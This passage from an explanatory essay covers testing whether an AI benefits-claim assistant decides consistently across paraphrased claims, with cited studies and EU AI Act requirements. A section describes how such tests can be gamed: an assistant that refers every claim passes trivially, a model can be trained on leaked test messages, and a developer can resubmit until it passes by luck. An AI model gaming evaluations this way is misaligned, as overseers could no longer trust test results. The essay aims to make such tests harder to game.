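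The second test is a search for the most damaging permitted rewording. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes one way to automate it. A model learns to write paraphrases using feedback from a second model that answers the questions. A wrong answer counts as a failure only if the paraphrase is judged equivalent to the original question, because otherwise the first model could most easily change the answer by changing what the question means.

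*Hallucination-R1* turns off random sampling in the model that answers, so one run per paraphrase is enough. For an assistant that samples its decisions, a tester could run each of 10,000 rewordings 20 times and then retest the 50 with the largest estimated distances. The retest should use only new runs and a 99.9% confidence level, which is strict enough for 50 tests. The tester should record a violation only if the lower confidence limit is above 0.05 and two people who haven't seen the decisions agree that the rewording is permitted.

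Uncertainty counts against the developer in the test of ordinary wordings, where the developer has to show that a pair is within the limit, but in the developer's favour in the search. A search that finds nothing therefore shows only that a damaging wording is hard to find with about £2,000 worth of runs, and a firm with £500,000 at stake could afford to spend much more. The agency should also look for unusual phrases that suddenly become common in incoming claims.

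### How a developer could game the test

An assistant that refers every claim to a caseworker has a TV distance of 0 between any two wordings, so it would pass both tests. No developer would sell it, but training that rewards only consistency pushes a model toward giving the same answer to every input, as happened with the chest X-ray model that answered "Yes" to everything.

In *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024) use the term "specification overfitting" for cases where a system improves on a metric that stands for some requirement, such as robustness, but gets worse at its main task or on other metrics. They examined 74 papers from 2018 to mid-2023 that measured such properties. In 62 of them, researchers tried to improve the property, and 48 papers studied how this affected other metrics. But 59 gave no recommendation on how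 developers should use the measurements.

Roth and colleagues also explain that checking overall accuracy may not be enough, because it can stay about the same when a system gets slightly better at common cases and much worse at rare ones. For the benefits assistant, the tester should report accuracy separately for applicants with unusual circumstances, such as a contract that is about to end. If a developer makes the assistant less sensitive to wording by having it ignore parts of the message, these details will probably be lost first.

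#### Pairs with a changed fact

A more direct remedy is to test pairs of messages that should get different answers. Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *SCORE*, designed such a test for questions about natural hazards, such as how well a particular city's electricity network would withstand a hurricane. They paraphrased each question, which should leave the answer the same, and also changed the hazard or location, which should alter it.

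GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 did almost equally well on the paraphrases. Their average consistency scores were 0.86 to 0.89, depending on which model did the scoring. But Gemini's answers changed less when the facts changed. Shomee and colleagues suggest that it gave more generic advice, which would still broadly apply somewhere else. A test with paraphrases alone would have missed this difference. (The scores measure how similar the answers are in meaning, so a score of 0.89 doesn't imply a TV of 0.11.)

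*SCORE* checks whether an answer changes, but not whether it changes to the right one. A benefits agency can be stricter because its rules determine the correct decision. Suppose a claim qualifies at an income of £900 a month but not at £1,900. The two messages can be identical except for one digit, and the assistant should approve the first at least 95% of the time and deny the second at least 95% of the time. The TV between them then has to be at least

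$$0.95-0.05=0.90.$$

An assistant that ignores the income or refers everything has a distance of 0 on this pair and fails. The pairs should include both large and very small changes of wording. Otherwise a developer could pass by training the assistant to react to how much the text has changed.

#### Training on the test, and trying again

A developer who has the test messages can train the assistant to treat those messages alike while other wordings still get different decisions, so the messages should stay secret until the test. Testing through the developer's online service gives the developer every message. Each set should therefore be used for only one official result, unless the tester can run the assistant on separate machines.

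The agency can then publish the old messages for developers to practise on. If the average distance is later 0.01 on the published messages and 0.06 on a comparable hidden set, much of the apparent robustness is probably specific to the published messages. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) similarly compares a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions in their original wording with its accuracy on paraphrases. A large drop on the paraphrases can mean that the model has memorised the published questions.

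Secrecy doesn't stop a developer from trying again. An assistant for which 5% of pairs exceed ε may have about a 3% chance of passing the test of ordinary wordings by luck. If its developer resubmits it 20 times with trivial changes, the chance of at least one pass is more than 40%. The agency should limit the number of attempts and keep a public record of all of them.

The system still needs to be retested after real changes. According to Zhao, the system under test includes the model's weights, the developer's instructions, the sampling settings, the documents the system can look up, its filters and the routing of requests. A change to any of these can make the old result invalid, and so can a change in who uses the system. Since a provider may change a model without telling its customers, the agency could also submit the same small set of messages every week and order a full retest if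 the decisions shift.

### What a test at temperature 0 leaves out

Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, propose a simpler protocol for use in risk management and regulatory assessments. The tester selects at least 100 prompts, generates 10 equivalent versions of each and runs every version once at temperature 0. A prompt's score is the share of its versions that give the most common answer, and Semantic Stability is the average score over all prompts. The tester also reports the share of prompts that score below 0.5 and the share that score at least 0.8.

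This takes only 1,000 runs, and it can work well for a system that operates at temperature 0. For a system that samples its decisions, the protocol can miss large differences between output distributions. Suppose the assistant approves a claim with probability 0.95 under one wording and 0.55 under another. At temperature 0 it approves both times, so the score is perfect. In ordinary operation, the TV is 0.40, and the choice of wording is worth £4,000. The protocol can also exaggerate small differences, as with the borderline claim whose chance of approval is 0.51 or 0.49. Nobody can run the test as written on a model that doesn't accept a temperature setting.

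Flouro and Chadwick also suggest what different scores should allow:

| Semantic Stability | Suggested use |
|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Not suitable for deployment |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | Limited-risk applications with monitoring |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | High-risk applications with human oversight |
| Above 0.9 | Minimum for safety components in high-risk systems |

These thresholds are not based on the harm that inconsistent answers could cause, and they look much too lenient for benefit claims. If 9 out of 10 wordings of every claim agree, 9 of the 45 possible pairs of wordings disagree, so the average distance is 0.20. If only 6 out of 10 agree, at least 24 pairs disagree, so the average distance is at least 0.53. The second system would fall on the border of the band for high-risk applications, even though two applicants who worded the same facts differently would get different decisions more than half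 the time. The worst-case distance is 1 in both examples.

The protocol does not protect against consistent mistakes, as Flouro and Chadwick emphasise. When they asked a small Qwen model for the largest planet in ten different ways, its most common answer made up only 0.2 of the responses. After they removed about a third of the model's parameters, that share rose to 0.6, because six of the ten responses named the sun. They advise testers always to report accuracy as well. Accuracy would catch this mistake, but changed-fact pairs would show more clearly whether a model has stopped using the details of the question.

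### What current law and standards require

The EU's AI Act is the most relevant law for an assistant of this kind. In examples on the European Commission's *Essential Services* page, software that assesses whether a person is eligible for public benefits, or decides which applications get priority, is high-risk even if it only makes a recommendation to a case handler. Software that only suggests which person or office should assess an application is not high-risk. An agency in an EU country therefore couldn't avoid the high-risk rules by calling its assistant a triage tool if the assistant also assesses eligibility.

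Article 15 of the Act covers the robustness of high-risk systems. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, as it stood in April 2026, names no paraphrase test and sets no numerical limit. It requires "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout a system's life. Two other provisions could apply to paraphrase:

- Paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, particularly those that arise from interaction with people. Different decisions on two wordings of one claim could reasonably count as an inconsistency.
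- Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's weaknesses to alter its outputs. This resembles a claims firm's search for a better wording, but applicants and their representatives are authorised to submit claims, so it isn't clear that the paragraph would apply to them.

These obligations don't apply yet. The Act originally set them to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those that control access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* says the substantive obligations are otherwise unchanged.

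A more precise test would probably have to come from harmonised standards, the technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Authorities presume that a system that meets these standards complies with the corresponding parts of the Act, unless someone shows otherwise. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which made the amendment, list the standards' late preparation as one reason for the heavy burden on companies. The law firm Freshfields notes that the standards would not have been ready for the original date.

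A standard that limits TV should also require a changed-fact test. Roth and colleagues argue that the Act implicitly assumes that every requirement has a metric that measures it accurately, and that changing a system to satisfy the metric won't make the system worse overall. If a standard used only a single number for paraphrase robustness, an assistant that refers every claim would violate both assumptions.

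The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary and lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, so it doesn't set a value for ε. Flouro and Chadwick link their protocol to two of its provisions, MEASURE 2.5 and 2.6, and to Article 15 of the AI Act, but these links are their own interpretation. For example, they cite Article 15(3) for technical solutions to inconsistency, but in the Commission's text that paragraph is about declaring a system's accuracy in its instructions for use. An agency that wants a paraphrase test before the European standards arrive can write one into its contract with the developer.
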